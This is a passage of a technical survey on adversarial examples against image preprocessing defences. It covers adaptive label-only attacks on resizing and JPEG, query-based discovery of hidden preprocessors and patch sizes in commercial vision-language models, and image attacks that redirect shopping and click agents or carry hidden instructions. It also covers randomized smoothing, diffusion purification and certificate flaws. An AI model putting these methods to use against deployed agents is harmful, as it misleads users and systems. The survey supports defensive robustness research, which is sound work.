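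The network was a ResNet-18 ImageNet classifier that takes images of 224 × 224 pixels. The researchers attacked 1,000 test images with 5,000 queries each and reported the mean L2 size of the perturbations on the raw images. Each reported mean is an upper bound on the mean required budget, because smaller perturbations that the attack did not find may exist.

### How a label-only attack wastes queries

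HopSkipJump was the strongest of the untargeted attacks they tried. It starts from a misclassified image, moves towards the original until it reaches the decision boundary, and then follows the boundary to reduce the distance. To find a useful direction, it adds small random perturbations u₁ to u_B to the current image x and averages them:

direction ≈ (1/B) · Σ φ(x + αu_b) · u_b

Here α sets the size of the test changes, and φ is +1 if the system answers wrongly and −1 if it answers correctly.

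A preprocessor makes many of these tests uninformative. Nearest-neighbour resizing from 1,024 × 1,024 to 224 × 224 uses only 4.8% of the pixels, so a random perturbation puts about 95% of its squared length into pixels that cannot affect the answer. An attack that ignores the resizing cannot distinguish these pixels from the others, so its final perturbation contains many useless changes. With rounding, a small test change may not alter any rounded value, in which case the attacker learns nothing new from the query.

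### Two attacks that include the preprocessor

The bypassing attack submits images already at the network's input size, so that resizing leaves them unchanged. It runs ordinary HopSkipJump on these small images, then searches for the smallest change to the original photograph that produces the same small image. For cropping, the attacker restores the original border. For resizing, the pseudo-inverse gives this change directly. The method works if applying the preprocessor twice has the same effect as applying it once and its outputs vary continuously.

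Rounding and JPEG do not produce continuous outputs, so Sitawarin and colleagues built a second method, the biased-gradient attack. To estimate the gradient, it preprocesses each test image before submitting it and averages the changes that remain after preprocessing instead of the changes it originally made. The estimate therefore concentrates on directions that survive preprocessing. The attack then passes the estimate back to the raw image through a differentiable version of the preprocessor.

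Its last step searches for a raw image z that minimises

‖z − x‖² + λ · ‖g(z) − v‖²,

where x is the original image and v is the adversarial image that the attack wants the network to receive. A small λ keeps z close to the original, so the attacker looks for the smallest λ that still produces a wrong answer.

### The measured distances

The table shows mean distances for untargeted HopSkipJump, with the best attack settings the researchers found in each case.

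| Preprocessing | Side of raw image (pixels) | Preprocessor ignored | Preprocessor included |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 224 | 3.6 | – |
| Cropping to 224 | 256 | 4.2 | 3.6 |
| Nearest-neighbour resizing to 224 | 1,024 | 16.5 | 3.7 |
| Bilinear resizing to 224 | 1,024 | 25.5 | 6.0 |
| Rounding to 4 bits | 224 | 9.7 | 3.1 |
| JPEG, quality 60 | 224 | 9.2 | 1.5 |
| A neural compressor | 256 | 25.1 | 15.8 |

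Most of the apparent protection disappeared once the attack included the preprocessor. The reported sevenfold increase in distance was also partly due to poor tuning. It came from HopSkipJump's default settings, and a better step size reduced the distance from 28.5 to 16.5 without knowledge of the resizing.

Image size explains nearly all of the remaining increase for nearest-neighbour resizing. The distance of 16.5 is 4.6 times the distance without preprocessing, and the raw image is also 4.6 times as wide as the network's input. If spread evenly, both perturbations would change each value by about 2.4 brightness levels, but the attack that ignored the resizing changed 21 times as many pixels, nearly all of which the network never receives. Distances in rows with different image sizes are therefore not directly comparable.

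Bilinear resizing left a larger distance because it averages raw pixels. If the attacker's change is spread evenly over the small image, the pseudo-inverse formula predicts that the distance grows by a factor of about 1.57, from 3.6 to 5.7, close to the measured 6.0. The increase is therefore weak evidence about the network's robustness.

Another attack, QEBA, was tested without knowledge of the preprocessor and with up to 50,000 queries per image. Its distance levelled off after about 10,000 queries and stayed larger than that of the informed attacks.

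### Did JPEG make the network easier to fool?

With JPEG at quality 60, the informed attack needed less than half the distance it needed without preprocessing. As compression increased from quality 100 to 80 to 60, the distance for the informed attack fell from 2.8 to 2.3 to 1.5, while the distance for the uninformed attack rose from 3.5 to 8.9 to 9.2. Someone who tested only the uninformed attack would have concluded that stronger compression gives better protection.

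One possible reason is that JPEG's rounding amplifies the perturbation. Compression also alters the clean image, which may bring it closer to a decision boundary. A third possibility is that JPEG merely made the search easier. Label-only attacks work better when they search fewer directions, and the biased-gradient attack concentrates on the directions that JPEG preserves.

The targeted attacks partly support the third explanation. JPEG reduced the distance for targeted HopSkipJump from 32.2 to 25.1. But QEBA, which already searches a smaller set of directions, needed 19.1 without preprocessing and 21.0 with JPEG. So the experiment does not show that JPEG lowered the required budget. Both 3.6 and 1.5 are upper bounds, and a better attack on the network without preprocessing might get below 1.5.

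Tuning the attack mattered as much as knowing the preprocessor. With default settings, the informed attack on JPEG at quality 60 found a distance of 22.2, fifteen times the tuned result. At quality 100, the untuned informed attack found a distance of 28.9, worse than the 5.7 found by the untuned uninformed attack. The failure of an adaptive attack with default settings is therefore weak evidence of robustness.

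### Neural compressors and chains of steps

The neural compressor kept a distance of 15.8, more than four times that of the network without preprocessing. This could reflect real robustness or a weak attack. The informed attack assumes that preprocessing an image twice gives the same result as preprocessing it once, which is not true of neural compressors. Its final search also tried 3 values of λ instead of 10, because gradients through these compressors take a lot of computation.

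Results for other compressors suggest the biased-gradient attack was not the best possible. Sitawarin and colleagues tested it on eight versions of these compressors and found distances between 6.6 and 15.8. For one version, an older method that also used knowledge of the preprocessor found a smaller distance than the biased-gradient attack did, 10.4 compared with 11.7.

Real systems usually apply several preprocessing steps, and knowing them reduced the attack distance by less than knowing a single step did. When images were resized from 1,024 to 256 pixels, cropped to 224 and rounded to 8 bits, targeted QEBA reached a distance of 122.4 if it ignored these steps and 97.9 if it accounted for them. With JPEG compression at quality 60 instead of rounding, the distances were 283.1 and 153.7.

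These chains are probably much less robust than the figures suggest. The attack distances were about 20 for cropping and 8-bit rounding when each was tested alone, and between 19 and 30 for resizing, depending on the method. Nothing in those steps explains the combination's distance of 97.9, so the attack probably worked poorly against the combination.

### Identifying the preprocessor with queries

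An attacker who doesn't know the preprocessor can often identify it. Sitawarin and colleagues first use about 40 queries to find two images that differ by one brightness level in a single pixel but get different labels. Both images lie so close to the decision boundary that almost any further change is likely to give them the same label.

The attacker then guesses a preprocessor and alters both images in ways that this preprocessor would remove. For example, an attacker who guesses that the system crops 16 pixels from every edge changes only pixels in that border. If the guess is right, the network receives the same two images and its answers stay the same. If the system crops less, some of the changes reach the network and probably alter an answer. The attacker repeats the test until the result is unlikely to be due to chance, then tries another guess if necessary.

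The researchers tested this on classifiers hosted by Hugging Face, which publishes the preprocessing settings of most models, so they could check the results.

| What the attacker has to identify | Queries (mean ± standard deviation) |
|---|---|
| Resizing, from a list of common sizes and methods | 48.7 ± 6.8 |
| Any central crop | 52.0 ± 1.3 |
| JPEG quality between 50 and 100 | 70.0 ± 22.8 |
| Resizing to any size from 200 to 800 pixels | 632 ± 543 |

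Attacking one image took 5,000 queries, so identifying a typical preprocessor adds about 1% to the queries needed for the first image. Even arbitrary resizing adds only about 13%, and the attacker has to identify the preprocessor only once per system. Keeping an ordinary preprocessor secret therefore gives little protection against anyone who can send queries. The method works only if the correct preprocessor is among the attacker's guesses, so it would fail against a step that depends on a long secret key.

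*Steal the Patch Size* (Hu, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026) extended this kind of identification to commercial vision-language models, including versions of GPT and Claude. Such models divide an image into square patches before processing it. The researchers asked them to count the cells in a coloured grid. When the cell edges line up with the patch edges, each patch contains a single colour and the model often miscounts. As the cells get larger, these miscounts recur at regular intervals, and the interval reveals the patch size.

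If the system resizes every image to S × S pixels, the attacker places the grid in a corner of a blank canvas of L × L pixels. Failures then recur whenever the cell size grows by

T = P·L/S,

where P is the patch size. If L is 1,024 and T is 32, S/P must be 32, which fits a 448-pixel image with 14-pixel patches or a 512-pixel image with 16-pixel patches. To choose between them, the attacker resizes test images to each candidate size in advance. The correct size should change the model's answers least often, because the system then has no further resizing to do.

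This takes many more queries than the method for ordinary classifiers. Hu and colleagues used 200 grids for each cell size and repeated the experiment six times. They report that the recovered settings improve attacks prepared on other models, because the attacker can avoid distortion from resizing and padding.

Trail of Bits also had to identify each commercial system's resizing algorithm before the instructions it hid in images would work. It created a set of test images to do this, so secrecy added some work but did not stop the attacks. Knowing that a system used bilinear resizing was not enough, because software libraries implement the same named algorithm differently, for instance in how they align pixels.

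### Face recognition

A face-recognition system first uses a detector to find the face, then crops and resizes it for the recognition network. In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness against Preprocessing used in Blackbox Face Recognition*, Croft, Du and colleagues (2025) gave the attacker full knowledge of the recognition network but not of these earlier steps. They altered 3,000 celebrity photographs with three existing attacks, each meant to stop the system from matching a picture to the right person.

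When the attacker and the system used the same face detector, the system failed to recognise at least 99% of the altered photographs. The effect of using different detectors depended on the pair. The failure rate fell to 22% when the attacker used Centerface and the system used OpenCV, but it was still 99% when the attacker used MTCNN and the system used RetinaFace, which crops faces similarly. The resizing method made little difference in most cases.

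The attacker can recover much of the lost success without knowing the detector. Croft and colleagues averaged the loss function over nine versions of the preprocessing at each step, five with different detectors and four with different resizing, much as EOT does. For one attack, LowKey, prepared mainly for MTCNN, this raised success against OpenCV from 66% to 90%. The average included OpenCV, however, so the result applies to an attacker who can list the likely detectors. It does not measure success against a detector left out of the average.

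Their main tests also kept the crop from the original photograph. When they ran the detector again on the altered photographs, the crop moved slightly, which weakened two of the three attacks even though the attacker and the system used the same detector. LowKey had lowered the similarity between the two versions of a photograph to −0.58, on a scale from −1 to 1 where a lower score means a worse match. With the new crop, the similarity was −0.30. A fully informed attacker would therefore have to predict how the perturbation moves the crop.

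### Attackers who do not know about the defence

Preprocessing can be very effective against an attacker who prepares an image without it and cannot adapt. In *How stealthy is stealthy?*, Panebianco, D'Onghia and colleagues (2025) altered pictures of cats so that a classifier labelled them as dogs, then compressed them with JPEG. They counted an image as surviving if the classifier's confidence in "dog" fell by less than 0.05. Only 2% of the images from the SimBA attack survived, and 15.33% of those from Square Attack, which changes large blocks of pixels.

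The paper's own attack, ECLIPSE, smooths its changes over neighbouring pixels, and 18.67% of its images remained successful after compression. This strict count understates the attack's resistance to compression, since 89.33% of its images lost less than 0.3 of the confidence. ECLIPSE stops as soon as the confidence exceeds 0.5, so even a small loss can make an image fail. An attacker who expected compression could continue to a higher confidence.

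In *MissClick*, Ran and Zhao (2026) tested models that read a screenshot and decide where to click. Their attack changed each pixel value by up to 16/255 and ignored the preprocessing. The table shows how often it caused any wrong click or a click on the attacker's chosen target.

| Model and goal | No preprocessing | JPEG, quality 75 | Gaussian blur |
|---|---|---|---|
| OS-Atlas, any wrong click | 75.07% | 19.61% | 20.92% |
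| OS-Atlas, chosen target | 44.86% | 4.55% | 3.12% |
| UGround, any wrong click | 72.93% | 16.83% | 13.09% |
| UGround, chosen target | 62.67% | 3.75% | 2.25% |

The preprocessing itself probably caused some of the remaining wrong clicks. JPEG reduced OS-Atlas's accuracy on clean screenshots from 84.20% to 79.25%, and UGround's from 88.29% to 87.50%. Ran and Zhao caution that the results do not establish robustness against an attack that includes the preprocessing.

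*Preference Redirection via Attention Concentration* (2026) altered a product photograph so that a shopping agent would choose that product from five. Agents chose it about 20% of the time without an attack and 83.7% with one. JPEG compression and blur substantially reduced the success rate when the attack did not include them, but an attack that included JPEG recovered much of the loss. The researchers therefore consider it unclear whether such preprocessing is a practical defence.

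Adapting to the preprocessing helped one of two attacks tested against commercial models, which attackers can reach only with images prepared on other models. *Stage-wise Attention-Guided Region Sequencing for Adversarial Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) added EOT to both attacks and measured their average success on four commercial models. Under JPEG, one attack improved from 40% to 46% and the other stayed at 38%. Under blur, the first improved from 36% to 46% and the second stayed at 35%.

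The protection therefore helps most when attackers get only one attempt and cannot test their images on a similar system. If a model's weights are public, an attacker can run the likely preprocessing steps on an image and change it if it no longer works before using it. Attackers can also test images by querying a commercial system, although the provider may notice thousands of unusual queries.

Attackers also have less need to know the preprocessing if they aren't restricted to faint changes. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) used an image generator to attack two models that control robots, without limiting the perturbation's norm. After JPEG compression at quality 10, which visibly damages a picture, the attack succeeded 90% of the time on one model and 100% on the other. Rounding and random noise left its success rate at 98% or higher.

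## Random noise and denoising before the network

Randomised smoothing makes many copies of an image, adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every value in each copy, and takes a vote among the labels that a classifier, called the base classifier, gives them. This vote can guarantee protection against adversarial examples, which adding noise only once cannot do.

### The smoothing theorem

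Suppose the base classifier gives answer A on a share p_A of all possible noisy copies of x, and no other answer has a share above p_B. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* proves that the vote still returns A after any perturbation with an L2 length below

R = (σ/2) · ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) ).

Φ(t) is the share of a standard normal distribution below t, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. Since p_B is at most 1 − p_A, the simpler radius R = σ·Φ⁻¹(p_A) is also valid when p_A exceeds one half. With σ = 0.25 and p_A = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(p_A) is 1.28 and R is 0.32.

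To see why, picture the noisy copies of x as a round cloud centred on x. A perturbation δ shifts the cloud without changing its shape. The attacker gains most if the base classifier answers A in the places the cloud leaves and something else in the places it enters. At a point z, the density of the shifted cloud divided by that of the original is

exp( δ·(z − x)/σ² − ‖δ‖²/(2σ²) ),

which depends only on how far z lies in the direction of δ. The worst possible base classifier therefore has a flat boundary perpendicular to δ, with A on the near side. For A to have a share p_A of the original cloud, this boundary must lie at a distance of σ·Φ⁻¹(p_A) from x. After the shift, A's share is

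Φ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ ),

which stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖ is below σ·Φ⁻¹(p_A). In the example, a perturbation of length 0.20 leaves A with at least 68% of the votes.

The proof assumes nothing about the base classifier, which may be non-differentiable or even random. The radius is the best possible from the vote shares alone, because for any longer perturbation, some base classifier with the same shares at x has a different winning class at the perturbed input. PixelDP, an earlier form of smoothing, used inequalities from differential privacy, which limits how much one person's data can affect a random output. These inequalities gave a smaller radius from the same noise and votes.

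### Estimating the votes

Nobody can classify every possible noisy copy, so a practical certificate uses a lower confidence bound on p_A, calculated from a sample of copies. If 900 of 1,000 copies are classified as A, and the bound has at most a 0.1% chance of being wrong, the bound is about 0.87 and the radius falls from 0.32 to 0.28.

The radius is limited even if all n copies get the same answer, because the bound on p_A is then 0.001^(1/n). For 10,000 copies the bound is 0.9993, so the radius cannot exceed about 3.2σ.

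Hu and colleagues, whose LipNeXt networks have certificates that don't depend on sampling, object that even an error rate below 0.1% is too high for some security applications, and that reducing it requires more copies. Certifying 50,000 ImageNet images with up to 100,000 copies each already takes more than 1,500 GPU-hours, according to *RRISE* (2026), which proposes training a second network to predict the vote shares instead.

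### Noise first or preprocessing first

If the noise comes before the preprocessor g, the system takes a vote over f(g(x + noise)). The theorem allows any base classifier, including f(g(·)), so the radius applies to the raw input whatever g does. This covers steps without a finite gain, such as rounding, JPEG and histogram equalisation.

If the preprocessor g is applied before the noise is added, the system takes a vote over f(g(x) + noise). The theorem then certifies the prediction within a ball of radius R around g(x), which gives a certified radius of R/L around the raw input x, where L is the gain of g. If the gain is 4, the radius of 0.32 becomes 0.08.

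Amplification can still do harm when the noise is added first. A step that multiplies every difference by 4 also multiplies the noise by 4, so the network classifies images with a noise level of 1.0 instead of 0.25. If the network is accurate only at noise levels up to 0.25, the designer has to reduce σ to 0.0625, and the radius is again 0.08.

The order of adding noise and applying g matters more when g amplifies some patterns more than others. The sharpening filter from earlier has an L2 gain of 9, so the R/L rule divides the radius by 9. But the filter increases the standard deviation of random noise only by a factor of √(5² + 4·1²), or about 5.4, because most noise does not resemble the checkerboard pattern that it amplifies by 9. If the noise is added first, the vote shares reflect the filter's effect on typical noise, and the proof does not depend on the filter's worst-case gain.

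### Split Lipschitz smoothing

*SPLITZ* (Zhong and Tandon, 2024) deliberately adds the noise later. It splits a network into two parts, adds noise to the output of the first, and takes a vote over the answers of the second. The first part plays the role of g, and training penalises it for large gain near the training images.

Their certificate uses a local gain. Let L(γ) be the largest ratio of ‖g(x′) − g(x)‖ to ‖x′ − x‖ over all x′ within a distance γ of x. If the second part has a smoothing radius R at g(x), the raw-space radius is at least

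max over γ of min{ R/L(γ), γ }.

The radius cannot exceed γ because the local gain bounds how much g amplifies perturbations only within γ of x. If R is 0.32 and g has a gain of 4 over all inputs but only 2 within 0.20 of x, the formula gives min{0.16, 0.20} = 0.16, twice the radius of 0.08 from the overall gain. A binary search can find a good value of γ for each image.

Scaling down the output of the first part alone would not help, because R would shrink along with the gain. Training therefore has to reduce the gain while keeping the classes apart. Zhong and Tandon split the network after just the first layer and certified 43.2% of CIFAR-10 images at a radius of 1.0, compared with 22.0% for ordinary smoothing.

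### Denoised smoothing

An ordinary classifier performs badly on very noisy images, so smoothing it gives small certified radii. The usual remedy is to train the classifier on noisy images. In *Denoised Smoothing*, Salman, Sun and colleagues (2020) kept the classifier f unchanged and placed a trained denoiser D between the noise and the classifier, so the system takes a vote over f(D(x + noise)).

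On ImageNet, smoothing an ordinary ResNet-50 certified only 4% of images at a radius of 0.5. The denoiser raised this to 33%, and a denoiser trained without access to the classifier, using other networks instead, reached 31%. A network trained from scratch on noisy images reached 52%. Because the method needs only the classifier's answers, Salman and colleagues could also apply it to commercial image-recognition services from Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Clarifai.

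The denoiser only has to remove Gaussian noise, whose distribution the designer has chosen, and does not have to recognise or remove the attacker's perturbation. If it removes the noise badly, the correct class gets fewer votes and the certified radius shrinks, but the certificate remains valid. Salman and colleagues found that training the denoiser to preserve the classifier's prediction gave better certificates than training it only to reproduce the original pixel values.

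### Diffusion models as denoisers

A diffusion model generates images by starting with random noise and removing it in many steps, so its training teaches it to remove Gaussian noise at many levels. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, combined an existing diffusion model with an existing classifier, without retraining either.

A diffusion model expects a mixture √α·x + √(1−α)·noise, where α depends on the step, while smoothing produces x plus noise of standard deviation σ. The two match if the designer multiplies the noisy image by √α and chooses the step at which

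σ² = (1 − α)/α.

A noise level of 0.5 on the diffusion model's own scale corresponds to α = 0.8. The model then estimates the clean image in one step, and the classifier labels the result. Because the model takes values from −1 to 1, distances are twice as large as on the usual scale from 0 to 1, so Carlini and colleagues divided their certified radii by 2.

A single denoising step worked better than the full generation process. Each random step adds noise and destroys some information about the original, and the model may generate details that belong to another class. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025), which uses differential privacy to certify a multi-step process, also found that extra random steps lowered clean accuracy. Several steps can help if they add no noise. Such a process raised a CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy on denoised images from 35.8% to 53.8% at a noise level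 of 1.0.

Training a denoiser on many levels of noise also seems to help. When Carlini and colleagues trained one only on noise with σ = 0.5, the classifier reached 60.1% accuracy on its output at that level, compared with 72.3% on the output of a standard diffusion model.

### Certified accuracy so far

The table gives the certified accuracy that each method's developers reported at different L2 radii. A dash means that neither the comparison by Carlini and colleagues nor the one by Zhong and Tandon includes a value.

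| Method | CIFAR-10, 0.5 | CIFAR-10, 1.0 | ImageNet, 0.5 | ImageNet, 1.0 | ImageNet, 2.0 | ImageNet, 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PixelDP | 2.0% | – | 16.0% | – | – | – |
| Ordinary smoothing | 43.0% | 22.0% | 49.0% | 37.0% | 19.0% | 12.0% |
| Denoised smoothing | 41.0% | 19.0% | 33.0% | 14.0% | – | – |
| Split Lipschitz smoothing | 63.2% | 43.2% | – | – | 31.2% | 23.9% |
| Diffusion denoiser | 63.0% | 32.1% | 71.1% | 54.3% | 29.5% | 13.1% |

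The diffusion denoiser is strongest at small radii. At larger radii, the noise hides more of the image, so the denoiser has to generate more of it. Part of the denoiser's advantage comes from classifiers trained on larger datasets. Fine-tuning the classifier on denoised images raised the two CIFAR-10 figures to 65.5% and 35.5%.

Each noise level suits a limited range of radii. With σ = 0.25, the diffusion system certified 71.1% of ImageNet images at a radius of 0.5 but none at 1.0, because the largest radius that can be certified with 10,000 noisy copies is 3.2σ, or 0.80. Raising σ to 1.0 made certification possible at a radius of 3.0 but reduced clean accuracy from 82.8% to 60.0%.

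An L2 radius of 1.0 allows an attacker to change one pixel by 255 brightness levels or 1,000 pixels by 8. But a perturbation of length 0.5 spread evenly over all 150,528 values in the image changes each by only a third of a level, whereas most of the L-infinity attacks described above could change every value by 8 levels. The 71.1% is therefore little evidence of robustness to those attacks.

Later methods have improved on these results. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, traced some lost votes to errors in the diffusion model's estimate of the noise. If the true noise is σe and the model estimates it as σê, the classifier receives

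x + σ·(e − ê).

They searched for noise that made this error most confusing to the classifier and trained the classifier on the results. They report higher certified accuracy than any earlier method on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The proof is unchanged because the classifier and denoiser both come after the noise.

*Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising* (2025) certified up to 6.4 percentage points more CIFAR-10 images than the original diffusion method, and its method took 53 seconds per ImageNet image. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) found that, of the methods compared, diffusion denoising still had the highest ImageNet accuracy at radii of 1.0 and 2.0, but it took 25.6 minutes per image, compared with 3.0 minutes for ordinary smoothing.

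### Randomised discretisation

Randomised discretisation adds noise to each pixel and then rounds it. Because the rounding comes after the noise, a vote over the results has the same certified radius as ordinary randomised smoothing. The noise also softens the jumps that make plain rounding fragile. With two levels and noise of standard deviation 0.25, raising a grey pixel from 0.495 to 0.505 increases the chance that it rounds to white only from 49.2% to 50.8%.

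A second certificate accounts for the information that rounding discards. For each pixel, it uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the probability distributions of the rounded value before and after the attack. This divergence measures how easily one can tell the two distributions apart. If the noise is independent across pixels, the divergences add up to K, the total for the image. By Pinsker's inequality, the attack can change the vote share of any answer by at most √(K/2).

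For example, take an image of 784 pixels, each pure black or pure white, with two levels and σ = 0.25. Noise turns a black pixel white 2.28% of the time. An attacker with an L-infinity budget of 0.015 can raise this to 2.62%. The divergence is about 0.00024 per pixel and 0.19 in total, so an answer with 90% of the votes keeps at least 59%. The perturbation can have an L2 length of 0.42, more than the 0.32 that the smoothing theorem covers.

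Plain rounding would remove this perturbation from pure black and white pixels, so the noise is useful only if some pixels lie near an edge between levels. For a pixel exactly on an edge, rounding reduces the divergence by only about a third, so the smoothing theorem may give the larger radius.

### Random steps without a proof

In all these certified systems, the guarantee comes from the noise and the vote. The denoiser or rounding step affects how many votes the right answer gets and, in the second certificate for randomised discretisation, how much information about the perturbation reaches the network.

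A vote over random rotations or sizes has no comparable guarantee. With Gaussian noise, the distributions around x and x + δ overlap, so many noisy copies of one could also have come from the other, and a small perturbation cannot change all the votes. If a preprocessor instead chooses one of 100 rotations at random, the original and the attacked image each produce 100 rotated images, and the two sets may have none in common. The network can then label every rotated copy of the original correctly and every rotated copy of the attacked image incorrectly.

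Attackers often don't have to account for such randomness. Gao and colleagues tested a preprocessor that rotated ImageNet images by a random angle of up to 90 degrees in either direction. With a budget of 8/255, 50 steps of projected gradient descent with one random draw per step fooled the system on every image. An attack with EOT that used 10 steps and five draws per step did no better.

They also retested five published random defences that other researchers had broken with EOT. Ordinary attacks without EOT succeeded on 96.1% to 100% of images when given suitable step sizes and enough steps, because the random errors in the gradient average out over many small steps. EOT did help against stronger randomness. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.5, an attack with 100 steps and 10 draws per step produced the chosen wrong label on 40.3% of images, compared with 34.8% for 1,000 steps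 with one draw each.

### Protection fades as the network adapts

A random preprocessor can lower accuracy on clean images, so designers usually train the network on preprocessed images. Gao and colleagues prove, under stated assumptions, that the protection shrinks as the network learns to ignore the randomness.

They illustrate this with inputs that consist of a single number x. The two classes, labelled −1 and +1, are equally common, and x follows a normal distribution around its label with a standard deviation of 1. The undefended classifier returns the sign of x. The preprocessor adds a random number with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of σ to x. The classifier at first stays unchanged, then learns to subtract the average shift of 1. Finally, the system takes a majority vote over many random draws.

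The values in the table are calculated from their formulas with σ = 1 and an attack budget of 0.5. The last column gives the share of initially correct answers that remain correct under attack.

| System | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Correct answers that survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| No preprocessing | 84.1% | 69.1% | 82.2% |
| Random shift, same classifier | 71.1% | 60.9% | 85.7% |
| Random shift, retrained classifier | 76.0% | 63.8% | 83.9% |
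| Random shift, retrained classifier, vote | 84.1% | 69.1% | 82.2% |

Gao and colleagues measure protection by the last column, which rises when the random shift is added and falls again as the classifier adapts. However, the random shift never improves robust accuracy as a share of all inputs. The apparent protection comes from excluding the extra errors that the preprocessor causes on clean inputs.

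Gao and colleagues found the same pattern on ten ImageNet classes, where they applied up to six random transformations from a defence called BaRT. Training the network on transformed images raised clean accuracy above 90%, but the attack success rate rose to nearly 100%. Training on noisy images also weakened the protection that Gaussian noise provided.

These results are compatible with the smoothing theorem. In the one-number example, the final vote returns the sign of x, just as the undefended classifier did, so the noise adds no robustness. But the theorem uses the vote shares to measure the robustness that the classifier already has. At x = 1.28, 90% of the votes are positive, and the theorem gives a radius of 1.28, which is the distance to the boundary. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* proves that, for every linear classifier with two classes, the vote leaves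 the answers unchanged and the radius equals the distance to the boundary. For a network with an irregular boundary, the vote can change the answers and make the system more robust than the network alone.

### Diffusion purification

Diffusion purification adds noise to an image, removes it with a diffusion model, and classifies the result. The best-known version is DiffPure, introduced in 2022. The steps resemble those of diffusion-denoised smoothing, but purification systems usually classify only one or a few cleaned images. Their developers measure robustness by attacking the system instead of proving it from a count of votes.

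Attacking such a system is difficult because the gradient must pass through many denoising steps, which can require more memory than a graphics processor has. Early attacks therefore used approximations, and better ones lowered the reported robustness. *PurSAMERE* (Hoang, Krumscheid and colleagues, 2026) cites a later test on CIFAR-10 that used 200 steps with 20 random draws each. In that test, DiffPure's accuracy fell from 92.5% on clean images to 42.2% under attack at a budget of 8/255.

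Accuracy fell further when attackers also knew the random numbers the purifier would use. Hoang and colleagues cite accuracies of 16.8% for one version of diffusion purification and 4.98% for another. This attacker is stronger than the usual white-box attacker, but the results show that most images have an adversarial example within the budget once the random numbers are fixed.

PurSAMERE uses a deterministic purifier so that it does not depend on secret randomness. It searches near the input for an image that a denoiser can reconstruct well after random noise is added, favouring images that can still be reconstructed well after a small further change. The random numbers are fixed, and the attacker knows them. Hoang and colleagues attacked it with BPDA at a budget of 8/255, using the identity function as the substitute for the purifier.

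| How far the purifier may move an image (L2) | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 91.18% | 48.17% |
| 2.5 | 88.45% | 63.35% |
| 3.0 | 85.68% | 69.08% |

With the purifier allowed to move images the largest distance, a longer attack with 200 steps on 1,000 images left accuracy at 67.9%. These figures are better than those for earlier purifiers, but the attack computes gradients as if the purifier were the identity function. That approximation may get worse as the purifier moves images further, which could explain some of the rise in accuracy from 48% to 69%. An attack that differentiates through the purifier's search, or learns a better approximation, would test this, and until one is run, 67.9% is an upper estimate of accuracy under attack.

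### Weaknesses that purifiers share

Keeping the purifier secret may not help much either. In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) prepared adversarial images using a simple diffusion purifier with three denoising steps, then tested them against eight other purifiers, including an averaging filter, JPEG and five diffusion methods. With a perturbation budget of 4/255, the images fooled the target systems 80.4% of the time on average.

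Wang and colleagues used only projected gradient descent with five random draws per step, and never queried the target purifiers. To compare the purifiers, they placed the same ResNet-50 classifier behind all of them, so the attacker knew everything except the purifier. The 80.4% result suggests that switching between purifiers at random gives little protection, because one perturbation can work against many of them. The result does not apply to a system whose classifier is also secret.

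### Purifiers for AI agents

*Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested preprocessing for an AI agent that had to choose the right product from five on a web page. The attacker altered the photograph of a wrong product by up to 64/255, which was visible but left the product recognisable. The table shows the loss in accuracy on clean pages and the agent's accuracy under attack. DC is a diffusion purifier that applies more noise to the parts of a page the agent attends to.

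| Preprocessing | Loss on clean pages | Attacker unaware | Attacker informed |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG, quality 60 | 3.0 points | 40.0% | 8.3% |
| Gaussian noise, 16/255 | 3.4 points | 39.6% | 12.1% |
| Diffusion, one noise level | 4.0 points | 85.0% | 50.8% |
| DC, four steps | 3.0 points | 87.5% | 57.5% |
| DC, four steps, more noise | 5.3 points | 89.2% | 80.8% |

JPEG lost most of its benefit once the attacker knew about it, while the diffusion purifiers kept much of theirs. But the informed attack ran for only 60 steps and averaged two noise draws per step. Gradients estimated this way become less reliable as the noise increases, so the 80.8% may partly reflect a weaker attack. Lin and colleagues describe the diffusion figures as upper bounds. Each figure is based on 60 pages, and the 95% confidence interval for the 57.5% runs from 45.0% to 70.0%.

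The results also depend on image size. Existing purifiers often shrink an image to 256 × 256 pixels because their diffusion model expects that size. On questions about text in photographs, this shrinking reduced the agent's accuracy by 35.7 points. Purifying the image in overlapping tiles at full resolution reduced accuracy by 4.0 points, although the agent then had to combine 20 random runs instead of eight.

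### Floating-point error

Even a smoothing certificate can fail, because its theorem assumes noise that can take any real value, while a computer can produce only finitely many values.

Suppose a program draws noise in multiples of 0.001 but stores sums with more decimal places. Every noisy copy of x = 0.5 is then a multiple of 0.001, while every noisy copy of x = 0.5004 is 0.0004 above one. A base classifier that outputs "cat" for multiples of 0.001 and "dog" otherwise votes unanimously for "cat" at 0.5. With σ = 0.25 and 10,000 copies, the formula gives a radius of 0.80, but a change of 0.0004 turns every vote into "dog".

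True Gaussian noise would almost never produce an exact multiple of 0.001, so this classifier would output "dog" at both points and the theorem would hold. Ordinary floating-point numbers can leave similar traces, because the gaps between them grow with their size and the rounding error in x + noise depends on x. A normally trained network is unlikely to respond to such tiny differences, but someone could build one that does to obtain a false certificate.

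The repair is to round the input to a fixed grid before adding noise from the same grid. Let G round a number to the nearest grid point. If x is already on the grid, then for any real noise n

G(x + n) = x + G(n).

Adding rounded noise to x therefore has the same effect as adding true Gaussian noise and then rounding. This rounding can be treated as part of the base classifier, so the theorem applies exactly to any two inputs on the grid. The program must draw each rounded noise value with the correct probability, and it must store values as whole numbers of grid steps so that the additions are exact.

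The first rounding happens before the noise, so it can reduce the raw-space radius. It moves each value by at most half a grid step, h/2. If the original image has d values and lies on the grid, a smoothing radius R guarantees a raw-space radius of at least

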